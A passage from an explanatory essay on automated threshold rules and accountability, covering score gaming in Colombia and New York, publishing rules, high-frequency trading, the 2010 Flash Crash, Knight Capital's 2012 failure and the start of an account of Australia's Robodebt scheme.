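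where *Z* is the error measured in standard deviations. So this person ends up in the higher level about 31% of the time. Someone whose true score is 1 point above the threshold has the same chance of ending up in the lower one. The risk falls quickly with distance:

| Distance of the true score from the threshold | Chance of landing on the wrong side |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 31% |
| 2 points | 16% |
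| 3 points | 7% |
| 4 points | 2% |

These numbers are illustrative, but real figures exist for a related tool that sets the funding class of Australian nursing home residents. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *AN-ACC Inter-rater Reliability Analysis* (2024) covers 1,098 residents, each scored by two assessors in mid-2024. The two assessors agreed on the class of 86.0% of residents. For the other 154 or so, the class depended on which assessor's answers counted, and for about 65 of them the two results were more than one class apart.

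On one scale of physical ability, which runs from 12 to 84, the two assessors gave the same score only 56.4% of the time, though their scores differed by little more than a point on average. Most of these small disagreements didn't change the resident's class, but a few did. The true variation is probably larger, because both assessors worked for the same organisation and saw the resident under the same conditions. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since two assessors can make the same mistake.

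### When it pays to cross the line

A person just below a threshold may also try to raise their score. If the score is *x*, the threshold is *t* and the benefit is worth *b*, it pays to do so when

cost of gaining (*t* − *x*) points ≤ *b*

Suppose a college gives a $1,000 scholarship to applicants who score 60 or more on a test, because students with those scores have done well in the past. Coaching adds a point for every $100 but doesn't make anyone a better student. An applicant who would score 50 without coaching can reach 60 for $1,000, which the scholarship just covers. The college therefore gives scholarships to everyone who would have scored 50 or more without coaching.

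The college could respond by raising the threshold to 70. An applicant who would have scored 60 can just afford enough coaching to gain the 10 extra points, and one who would have scored 59 can't afford enough to gain 11. If everybody calculates correctly, the scholarships go to exactly the students the college wanted. But the good students who would have scored between 60 and 69 now have to buy coaching to prove they are good enough, which they already were. An applicant who scores 65 without coaching, because they think it's dishonest or have never heard of it, doesn't get a scholarship.

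*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the general form of this problem as a game. A "jury" publishes a rule, and a "contestant" reads it and decides whether to change how they appear to it, given the cost. In the paper's example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, so parents fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues proved that a designer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when the costs have a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. For general cost functions, the problem is computationally intractable. In tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, their method outperformed a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

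A stricter rule is more troubling when it burdens honest applicants than when it burdens spammers. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the "social burden" of a rule as the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to be accepted. In the paper's model, an institution that raises its threshold to make more accurate decisions in the face of gaming always increases this burden.

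The burden can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. If coaching costs $200 a point for students who live far from the city, a student with 64 would have to pay $1,200 to reach 70, and so would give up a scholarship that the college wanted her to have. Milli and colleagues suggest a compromise threshold that allows some gaming but reduces the burden on honest people. They point out that creditworthy Americans already open extra credit lines just to improve their scores.

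Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, proved that any fixed threshold in a model of this kind treats some nearly identical people very differently. With the threshold at 70, the applicant with 60 pays $1,000 and succeeds, while the applicant with 59 pays nothing and fails. They propose drawing the threshold at random from a range, so that one more point only slightly improves a person's chances. This is fair in the sense that similar people have similar chances, but it would be hard to tell Anna that she would have received the allowance if a different number had been drawn.

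In these models, the applicants game the scores, and they know what it takes to gain each point. But in two large field studies, the officials and teachers who handled the scores changed them.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began giving poor families subsidised health insurance based on a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Local officials interviewed households about their homes, schooling and income, and a computer program calculated the score. Urban families qualified if they scored 47 or less. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

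In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined records collected between 1994 and 2003 on about 18 million people in towns and cities. If everyone had answered honestly, the number of people at each score should have changed smoothly around the threshold of 47. From 1998, the number dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew over the following years. Household surveys that had no effect on anyone's benefits showed no such drop. Camacho and Conover also found that the formula, the 1999 recession and the order in which towns interviewed people could not explain it.

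They then recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. The results mostly matched the recorded scores, so the cheats had generally changed the answers to get the score they wanted from the program. In one municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them fell below the threshold.

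The drop was larger in places where elections for mayor were close, which suggests that politicians were buying votes. Weaker evidence suggests there was less cheating where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organisations. Camacho and Conover estimate that roughly three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. Some of those people may have been in need, in which case the cheating corrected mistakes in the formula, but an official who wants votes has no particular reason to choose the neediest.

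The timing closely matches the release of the formula but doesn't prove the pamphlet caused all the cheating. Many Colombians at first believed that an interview was enough to qualify. As they learned they needed a low score, politicians had more to gain by providing one.

### New York's pass mark

Teachers in New York had kinder motives. High-school students there take the Regents exams, and during the study they generally needed at least 55 or 65 in five core subjects to graduate, depending on the diploma and the year they entered school. Teachers at the student's own school marked the papers, including the essays. The rules required them to re-mark maths and science papers that scored between 60 and 64.

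Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied New York City students' test results in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*. According to Andrews (2016), students were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. Students could hardly have aimed for exactly 65, because only the markers had the chart that converted raw marks into final scores. Dee and colleagues estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers lifted more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff.

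The manipulation fell by about 80% in 2011, when the state told schools to stop re-marking papers just below the cutoffs. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools began marking the papers at central locations. School ratings and performance pay could not explain the manipulation, and Dee and colleagues concluded that teachers mainly wanted to help students.

The threshold made a one-mark difference decisive, and teachers who tried to soften it by lifting marks helped weaker students but harmed some stronger ones. The researchers compared how students' later results changed as the reforms took away the chance of a lifted mark. A lifted mark raised a student's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points. But it also reduced the chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by 9.8 points, apparently because some students moved on without having learned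 the basics.

Teachers also raised scores unequally. They raised about 24% of marginal scores at schools where the practice was relatively rare, and almost 60% where it was common. These teachers used discretion much as Anna's supporters would like an official to, but they wrote down no reasons, so a student whose mark stayed at 64 could not ask why a classmate's was raised.

Australia may see something similar. According to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, assessment answers can now be amended after the IAT produces an outcome, which may change the person's level. An assessor who can't override the score may therefore be tempted to reconsider the answers instead. The department says it wants to capture all the relevant information, which is reasonable if the first interview missed something. Unlike the New York teachers' changes,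 these will be traceable, because the delegate can see both the original and the revised outcome.

### Publishing the rule

People need to know how a rule works to challenge it, and the same knowledge can help them game it. This is a drawback of the European court's suggestion that a company tell people how different data would have changed the result. If Anna's town tells her that one night in hospital would have given her 5 more points, she has an argument against the table and a reason to visit the emergency department.

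Colombia's government responded to the cheating by introducing a new questionnaire in 2003 and keeping the new formula secret. But it had originally explained the formula to the officials who controlled the data, so the episode is weak evidence of what would have happened if ordinary families had also received it. Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found individuals manipulating their answers even under the new system. Eticas Foundation's *SISBEN welfare indexing leads to exclusionary outcomes* reports that people who believe the score has misclassified them have taken cases to Colombia's constitutional court. They are in a weak position if they can't see how the government calculated the score.

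Hardt and colleagues also doubt that secrecy is a lasting defence, since rules leak and outsiders can work them out by comparing results. People with good connections or paid advisers are likely to find out first.

The conflict is narrower than agencies often suggest. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that publishing a fact about a rule creates a serious risk of gaming only under four conditions:

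- The rule measures what it is meant to measure so loosely that there is room to cheat.
- People can change the characteristic in question.
- Changing it costs them less than they gain.
- The change improves their score without making them any more deserving.

A town could safely publish the points it gives for age, because nobody can change their age. Publishing the points for a hospital stay is riskier, because people could arrange a stay to gain them. If Anna did this but really needed the allowance, Cofone and Strandburg would not call it gaming, because they count this as correcting the rule's mistake. Her stay would still take up a hospital bed for the night, which is a good reason to change the table.

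Cofone and Strandburg also warn that an agency may cite the risk of gaming to hide a bad rule. They propose giving different information to different people. An agency can publish its error rates, and how they differ between groups, without helping anyone cheat. If those figures look bad, it should have to justify them or reveal more. An auditor could see details that applicants can't. This would expose many faults in a rule, though an applicant would have to trust the auditor to find the one that affected her.

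Another compromise is to publish a range. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies such rules, assuming that people act only if they are sure to succeed. Suppose the college keeps its real threshold at 60 but announces only that it lies between 60 and 70. An applicant with 55 would have to pay $1,500 to be safe, so she doesn't try. The honest applicant with 65 gets the scholarship without coaching, which he couldn't have done if the college had raised the threshold to 70. But a nervous applicant with 61 may spend $900 on coaching he doesn't need. Hikri and Rosenfeld found, using simulated behaviour, that the right amount of ambiguity can make decisions more accurate. But if a benefits office published only a range, a refused applicant couldn't check that the town had used the right threshold.

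Where possible, it is better to use facts that are hard to fake. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) estimated how hard it was for people to manipulate different kinds of behaviour, and built rules that took this into account. In a large field experiment in Kenya, these rules worked better than standard ones, and the method is designed to work even when the whole rule is public. An agency that follows this approach can show people the rule, but may have to give up some useful predictors because they are easy to fake.

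### Sliding scales, review bands and appeals

A sliding scale removes the jump. In the Australian example, the budget could rise by $1,026.10 for each point between 50 and 60. An error of 2 points would change a person's budget by about $2,052, and nobody would lose $10,261 because of a single point. But a person who scored 59 would get $39,703 instead of $30,468.51. If scores were evenly spread, people now in level 4 would get about $4,617 more on average, so the government would have to spend more or pay less to people at the lower end of each level.

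Whether a sliding scale reduces gaming depends on how much it costs to gain a point by cheating. If a point costs $2,000, anyone up to 5 points below a threshold has a reason to cheat, while nobody does under a sliding scale. If it costs $500, everybody has a reason to cheat a little under the sliding scale. Some benefits also can't be divided. A student either gets a diploma or doesn't, and only one person can have the last place in a care home. Adding more levels can partly substitute for a sliding scale because it makes the steps smaller, but it also puts more people close to a boundary.

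Another option is to have a person decide the close cases. If an official reviewed every score from 57 to 63, someone with a true score of 59 would have only about a 2% chance of being wrongly scored above the band and avoiding review. With one threshold on a 100-point scale and evenly spread scores, about 7% of cases would need review. Eight levels have seven thresholds, so bands of the same width would cover about half of all applicants. The bands also create new cutoffs, although missing a review by one point is less serious than missing the money.

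New York's re-marking rule was a review band with two design flaws. It covered only scores below the pass mark, and the reviewers worked at the student's own school. A better version would cover both sides of the threshold, use reviewers from elsewhere and hide the original score from them. Averaging two independent assessments would be simpler, but it would double the cost of assessment. In the earlier example, it would reduce the chance of a wrong level for someone 1 point from the threshold only from 31% to 24%.

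Appeals cost less because most people don't make them. They are also one-sided, since hardly anyone appeals against getting too much money. If everyone who fell short could have one new, independent assessment, a person whose true score is 1 point above the threshold and who used it when refused would have about a 10% chance of being wrongly refused, down from 31%. A person 1 point below the threshold who did the same would have a 52% chance of getting the higher level, up from 31%. A government may reasonably accept those extra payments to wrongly refuse fewer people. But the benefit goes to people who know how close they were and have the energy to appeal.

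A fresh assessment would do nothing for Anna, because every assessor would find the same 45 points.

Whichever remedy an agency chooses, it can also publish how many people receive each score. This costs almost nothing and doesn't reveal the formula. An unexplained cluster of scores on the favourable side of a threshold, like those in Colombia and New York, would give an auditor a reason to ask who had been changing the answers.

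## What high-frequency trading shows

Colombian officials who lowered voters' poverty scores were exploiting a gap between a rule's output and the facts it stood for. Traders profit from similar gaps through arbitrage, which usually means buying something at one price and selling it elsewhere for more. Since about 2000 they have left much of this work to software that trades automatically at high speed. By 2009 this high-frequency trading made up more than 60% of transactions on US stock markets, according to *Constructing Envelopes* by Marti, Lawrence and Steele. Markets therefore provide a long record of fixed rules acting faster than anyone can supervise, and of attempts to hold someone accountable for the damage.

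### How an exchange matches orders

A modern stock exchange is essentially a computer that keeps a list of orders. Buyers state the most they will pay, and sellers state the least they will accept. When a new order matches one on the list, the computer completes the trade. It fills the orders with the best price first and, among orders at the same price, the one that arrived earliest. It processes messages one at a time.

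Buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same moment, so exchanges depend on market makers, firms that constantly offer both to buy and to sell. MacKenzie's *The War Among Algorithms* gives the example of a market maker that buys a hundred shares at $31.50 and sells them at $31.51. The difference, called the spread, is the firm's compensation for being available. One cent a share is very little, so the largest market makers trade hundreds of millions or even billions of shares a day.

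Other programs wait until a market maker's price looks wrong and then trade against it. They often use simple, widely known clues. The classic one is the price of index futures, contracts whose value follows the stock market as a whole. The futures trade in a data centre outside Chicago, while the shares themselves trade in New Jersey. When the futures price jumps, share prices almost always follow a tiny fraction of a second later. Until then, the market makers' prices in New Jersey are out of date, and market makers rush to cancel them while their rivals rush to trade at them. Economists call the rivals' tactic latency arbitrage (latency means delay).

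### Five equally fast firms

Suppose a share is worth $10.00, and a market maker offers to buy 100 shares at $9.99 or sell 100 at $10.01. A price jump in Chicago then makes the share worth $10.05. Anyone who buys all 100 shares at $10.01 before the market maker cancels the offer gains 4 cents a share, or $4.

Five equally fast firms, including the market maker, see the jump at the same instant. The market maker sends a cancellation and the other four send orders to buy. The exchange has to process one message first, and luck determines which. With *N* equally fast firms, the market maker has only a 1/*N* chance of cancelling in time, here one in five. Its average loss is therefore 4/5 × $4 = $3.20, and each of the other four firms gains $0.80 on average.

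These firms all have the same information. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the profit comes from the design of the exchange. Even if everyone receives the same news at the same time, the exchange's computer handles messages one by one, so one firm's order must come first and earn the profit. Exchanges have kept the practice of serving the earliest order first from the days of human trading, when nobody measured arrival times in millionths of a second.

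Investors pay for this. Someone who buys from the market maker at $10.01 when the share is worth $10.00 pays it half the spread, or $1 on 100 shares. If four investors trade between one jump and the next, the market maker collects $4, loses $3.20 on average and keeps $0.80. Each of its rivals expects to make the same amount from sniping, so no firm has a reason to switch roles. If market making earned more than sniping, a rival would offer a narrower spread and take the business, and if it earned less, the market maker would start sniping at other firms' prices instead.

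With 100 firms the market maker would lose $3.96 on average and keep 4 cents, and each rival would also expect 4 cents. The spread would still be 2 cents. The general condition in the model is

λ₁ × *s*/2 = λ₂ × E[max(*J* − *s*/2, 0)]

where *s* is the spread, λ₁ is how often investors trade, λ₂ is how often the share's value jumps, *J* is the size of a jump and E means the average. The left side is what investors pay and the right side is the total prize for trading at stale prices. *N* does not appear, so more competition between fast firms doesn't make trading any cheaper. More frequent jumps do make it dearer. If only two investors traded between jumps in the example, the spread would have to widen to about 3.3 cents.

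Firms compete on speed instead. They send prices from Chicago to New Jersey by microwave, which is about two milliseconds faster than glass cable because light travels more slowly through glass. The fastest microwave links now differ by no more than a millionth of a second. One of MacKenzie's informants, who worked with specialised trading chips, found it "mind-numbing" that highly trained people work night and day to save nanoseconds, but a firm that stopped doing so would lose nearly every race to trade first.

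### An auction every tenth of a second

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then complete all the possible trades at a single price. In the example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, its four rivals would have to outbid each other for the same 100 shares. This would push the price towards $10.05, so the market maker would get roughly what the shares were worth.

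Speed would still matter if news arrived just before an auction. If auctions were held every tenth of a second, a firm 10 microseconds faster than its rivals could use news from the last 10 microseconds, or one ten-thousandth of the interval. Even this small advantage could matter, depending on the auction's rules. *Latency Advantages in Common-Value Auctions* (2025) models auctions in which one bidder can act later than the rest and so see more recent prices, and suggests that this may discourage others from bidding at all. An exchange that adopted batch auctions would need to ensure that nobody could bid after everyone else.

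Budish, Cramton and Shim also recommended the idea to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. They argued that trading in batches would give regulators a clearer record of events and make small crashes less likely, since continuous trading is designed as if computers were infinitely fast. Few exchanges have adopted it. Some have instead tried "speed bumps", which typically add a delay of about three milliseconds to orders that take a market maker's price. MacKenzie reports that regulators often see these delays as unfair discrimination between traders.

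### What failed messages revealed

For years, it was hard to tell whether latency arbitrage was a serious cost. The writer Michael Lewis said the market was "rigged", while a lobbyist for high-frequency firms called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Ordinary exchange data could not show who was right, because orders that lose the race arrive too late to change the order book and so are not recorded there.

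Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) solved this in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* by getting the messages themselves. Aquilina and O'Neill worked at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, and the researchers used a legal request to obtain nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015, including the exchange's replies to firms whose orders or cancellations had come too late.

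Shares in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the loser's message arrived first, but small random delays inside the exchange put the winner ahead. Races accounted for 22% of trading in these shares. Six firms won 82% of the races, mostly at the expense of firms outside the six.

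The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner lost money within a second. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets. They cost an ordinary investor about half a basis point (0.005%), or 50p on a trade of £10,000. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that an exchange design without these races would make trading 17% cheaper.

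Lewis and the lobbyist both exaggerated, since fifty pence is too small an amount to call a swindle, and a practice that accounts for a fifth of all trading in large British shares is not a myth.

High-frequency firms can better defend themselves by arguing that electronic trading has made markets much cheaper. Human market makers charged high prices, often because they faced little competition. Marti and colleagues recall that in the 1990s, dealers on the American exchange Nasdaq even fixed prices among themselves at the expense of small investors. Software costs less than rooms full of traders. It can also adjust prices quickly as conditions change, which reduces a firm's risk and allows the firm to offer a narrower spread. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from people to computers reduced trading costs overall.

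However, they note that most of the improvement seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when firms were replacing people with computers. This is a good argument against going back to human dealers, but a much weaker one for a race over millionths of a second, since batch auctions would keep the software and remove only the reward for being slightly faster.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

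Latency arbitrage takes a little money from many people, most of whom never notice, but automated trading did visible damage on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, according to CNNMoney (2010). The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, investigated together. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of the agencies' account.

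Prices were already volatile that day, and fewer people than usual were offering to trade. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It left the selling to an algorithm that targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They rarely hold large positions for long, so they soon began to sell, often to each other, which raised the trading volume. The algorithm sold more when volume rose. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, its target for the next minute was to sell 1,800. If traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 60,000, the target rose to 5,400, even though there were no more real buyers than before.

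At about 2:45, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about half of all trading in that time, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that buy orders fell from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

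Individual shares kept falling. Many trading firms' systems had shut down automatically, and their staff had to decide whether to switch them on again. There were hardly any buyers for small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once it falls to a set price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 level. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

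The exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price and let the others stand. This was also a numerical rule. If a share had stood at $40 at 2:40, an investor who sold it at $16.00 got it back, while one who sold at $16.10 lost nearly $24 and had no remedy. But the first investor got relief without proving anything, and far sooner than most people get it from a benefits office.

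Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders in the futures market did not change their behaviour when prices fell. They and the slower market makers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Market makers in that contract had no duty to keep buying. The high-frequency programs' usual behaviour had a disastrous result because of what the seller's algorithm was doing at the same time.

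### Who took the blame for the crash

CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that regulators published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and a full report on 30 September. By the time CNNMoney identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas, regulators had already said they were satisfied that a large seller under investigation was only hedging, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, and hedging is legal even with a poorly designed algorithm.

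Five years later, American prosecutors brought the criminal case against someone else, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded on the Chicago exchange from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. He had done this on the day of the crash. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports that he faced 22 charges with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison, but pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He also agreed to forfeit $12.9 million, according to Markets Media's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Fraud, Spoofing*.

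Sarao had already spent four months in a London jail when a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020. Prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them find other cheats. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash. Sarao deserved punishment for deceiving people, but the regulators' 2010 account had explained the crash without reference to him.

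Nobody was punished for the way the selling algorithm and the fast traders' programs interacted. The crash resembles the earlier case of the bank that closed a customer's account after two suppliers made changes that were harmful only in combination, except that here someone at Waddell & Reed, or whoever supplied its software, had chosen to make the algorithm ignore price. That was imprudent when traders were already so nervous, even if no one could have foreseen a fall of 1,000 points. The regulators could still reconstruct events to the second and change the rules. In May 2010 the SEC's chair was already working with exchanges on automatic trading pauses for any share whose price moved too far.

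### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its failure on 1 August 2012 was easier to trace because it started inside one firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

Knight's order router divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg did this too, and it stopped when a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the software, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

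In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Programmers reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so that it would switch on the new code. A technician then copied that code to only seven of the eight servers, and no procedure required a colleague to check the work.

From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as warnings, and staff did not act on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because no counter stopped it. Over the next 45 minutes, it made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

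Senior staff soon saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both what it had bought and what it had sold. If the positions built up evenly, the account passed its limit in less than a second.

The technology team had no instructions for disconnecting the router, so it looked for the fault while trading continued. The team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but this set off Power Peg on those servers too.

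The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and came close to bankruptcy. It merged with another trading firm, GETCO, the year after the error. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of the loss, in the agency's first case under a new rule on access to markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

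The SEC acted against the firm, not the technician who missed the server. That seems right, because letting one person's mistake cost $460 million was a bigger failure than the mistake itself. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but never asked whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

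### Limits, kill switches and named people

The rule that Knight broke dates from November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must keep a written description of the controls and review them regularly. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

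Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate in March 2012, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he hadn't noticed. Eight senior employees had signed a report to him with a similar error, and all of them believed the firm was complying. The reviews behind these signatures had never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. When a person is named in advance, a forum knows whom to question, but that person may not have understood the system and may not face consequences if they haven't.

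European rules go further. Since 2018 the EU's revised Markets in Financial Instruments Directive and its technical standards have required firms to test trading algorithms and limit the price and size of their orders. Firms must also have a kill switch that cancels all their outstanding orders at once, and high-frequency firms must keep a record of every order in time sequence. Someone designated by senior management must approve each new algorithm. Britain added a requirement that firms certify every year that the staff who approve or oversee trading algorithms are fit for the job. In July 2025 the British Treasury proposed removing this certification regime from statute and letting regulators design a lighter one.

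Regulators also found it hard to say what an algorithm was. A German law of 2013 requires firms to label each order with a number identifying the algorithm behind it, so that exchange staff can spot manipulation. For *What is an algorithm?*, Coombs (2016) interviewed 20 people involved in implementing the law. They had to decide where one algorithm ends and another begins, and whether to define an algorithm by its code or by its trading strategy. The law also required a new number after a "material change", a term nobody had clearly defined. Compliance officers used their own judgement, so firms differed widely in how many numbers they used.

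Coombs nevertheless thinks the rule may be useful. Surveillance staff at exchanges said the numbers helped them see how different firms' algorithms interacted. The rule also gave compliance officers a reason to make traders and programmers explain what their software did. His findings are tentative, and regulators have an interest in praising their own rule, but an imperfect label is better than none if it leads someone inside the firm to ask what an algorithm does.

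Marti and colleagues use the term "envelope" for limits on what goes into an algorithm and what comes out. They studied how American officials, exchanges and others built one around high-frequency trading between 2009 and 2016, and argue that no one had to understand the algorithms completely. Price pauses and capital limits work whatever the code looks like. They conclude that the envelope made high-frequency trading an unproblematic part of the market. That conclusion is too generous, since the envelope did not stop latency arbitrage, but such limits can contain failures like a crash or a runaway router.

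### What carries over to a benefits office

Marti and colleagues mention a Danish government agency that restricted where staff could use its machine-learning software, what inputs the software could take and what outputs it could produce. So at least some of the controls used in trading can also work in public administration.

Power Peg resembles the untraceable old rules in the Dutch child-benefit software. Waddell & Reed's algorithm left out the price, much as Anna's points table leaves out whether her husband can lift her. In both settings, the rule can harm people without anyone intending it and before anyone has had time to object.

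The main difference is who loses money from an error. Knight's error cost it $460 million, and its managers knew within minutes that something was wrong. When Anna's town wrongly refuses her, it saves money, and nothing alerts it to the mistake. A benefits office can therefore ignore its errors for years and even meet its budget more easily, while a firm that ignores its errors may not survive.

This contrast has limits, because markets penalize an error effectively when the firm that makes it also holds the losing position, but do little about losses spread over thousands of other people. Knight's orders moved the prices of dozens of shares by more than 5%, so some other traders got worse prices and others got better ones. Investors who sold at $16.10 in the Flash Crash lost money because of a feedback loop they had no part in, and everyone who trades pays for latency arbitrage through the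 spread.

People can also avoid a market more easily than a benefits system. An investor who dislikes fast traders can trade less often or use an exchange with a speed bump, but Anna has only one town to apply to.

The town could easily copy some of the trading rules. A named official could certify every year that someone had tested the points table on real cases. The certificate would have to describe the tests, so a vague reference to "processes" like Knight's would not be enough. The town could also have colleagues check every software change before it goes live, and set an alarm on its own results that would go off if, for example, refusals doubled within a week.

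Pausing a benefits system needs more care than pausing a market. Stopping trade for five seconds hurt hardly anyone, but stopping benefit payments for five days would leave some people without food. A kill switch for a benefits office should block new refusals, reductions and debts while existing payments continue. The town would overpay some people during the pause, but it would at least bear the cost of its own error.

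In the London study, Aquilina and colleagues could measure the races only because the exchange had kept failed messages. A benefits office, by contrast, usually counts the applications it grants or refuses, but someone who gives up halfway through a form may not appear in its figures. If the office kept unfinished applications, and an auditor had the legal power to demand them, as the British regulator had for the exchange's messages, the auditor could see where the rule was leading people to give up before they received a score.

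Markets also have people who profit from correcting a wrong price. When a fast firm pays $10.01 for a share now worth $10.05, it removes the outdated offer, and the next offers will be close to $10.05. The trade moves the price in the right direction, but the benefit to society is tiny because the market maker was about to correct the price itself. Slower arbitrage is more valuable because it finds mistakes that nobody else has noticed.

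Gaming a welfare threshold has no such effect. When Colombian officials changed a family's answers to get its score below 47, the threshold stayed at 47 and the records became less accurate. If Anna arranged a night in hospital, the town's data would seem to confirm that people who need help go to hospital. The table would still be wrong for the next woman with a frail husband, and nobody could make money by correcting it.

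## Who answered for it after automated rules failed

Nobody profits from correcting a wrong benefits rule, so the correction has to come from a court, a parliament, an ombudsman, a journalist or somebody inside the agency. Enough has happened in four public failures, two in Australia and one each in the Netherlands and Michigan, to show who corrected the rules, how long it took and what happened to the people in charge.

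### Robodebt

Australia calculates unemployment benefits by the fortnight. People report what they earned in each fortnight, and the payment falls as earnings rise. The tax office holds income totals for longer periods. The Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, divided each total evenly among the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's income in each one.

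Suppose a worker earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, or $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and then loses her job and earns nothing in the other 13. In the second half she claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight, which (to keep the sums simple) falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns over $100. She truthfully reports no income and gets the full $600. Later a computer divides $26,000 by 26 and concludes that she earned $1,000 a fortnight all year. On that income her benefit would have been

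600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $150

so she appears to have been overpaid by $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 over the 13 fortnights. She actually owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes, but many people claim benefits precisely because their pay has changed. The author of an expert report on averaging pointed out in The Conversation that it was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

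The government asked people to explain the difference between the two figures. If they couldn't, perhaps because they had thrown away old payslips, it declared a debt and could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at at least $1.763 billion, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about $751 million from some 381,000 of them. Some victims went without food and some took their own lives, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

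Officials had known of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required assessments to use actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed a briefing which mentioned that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later left out averaging and wrongly stated that income would be assessed in the same way as before. The Royal Commission into Robodebt later found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the legal problem had disappeared.

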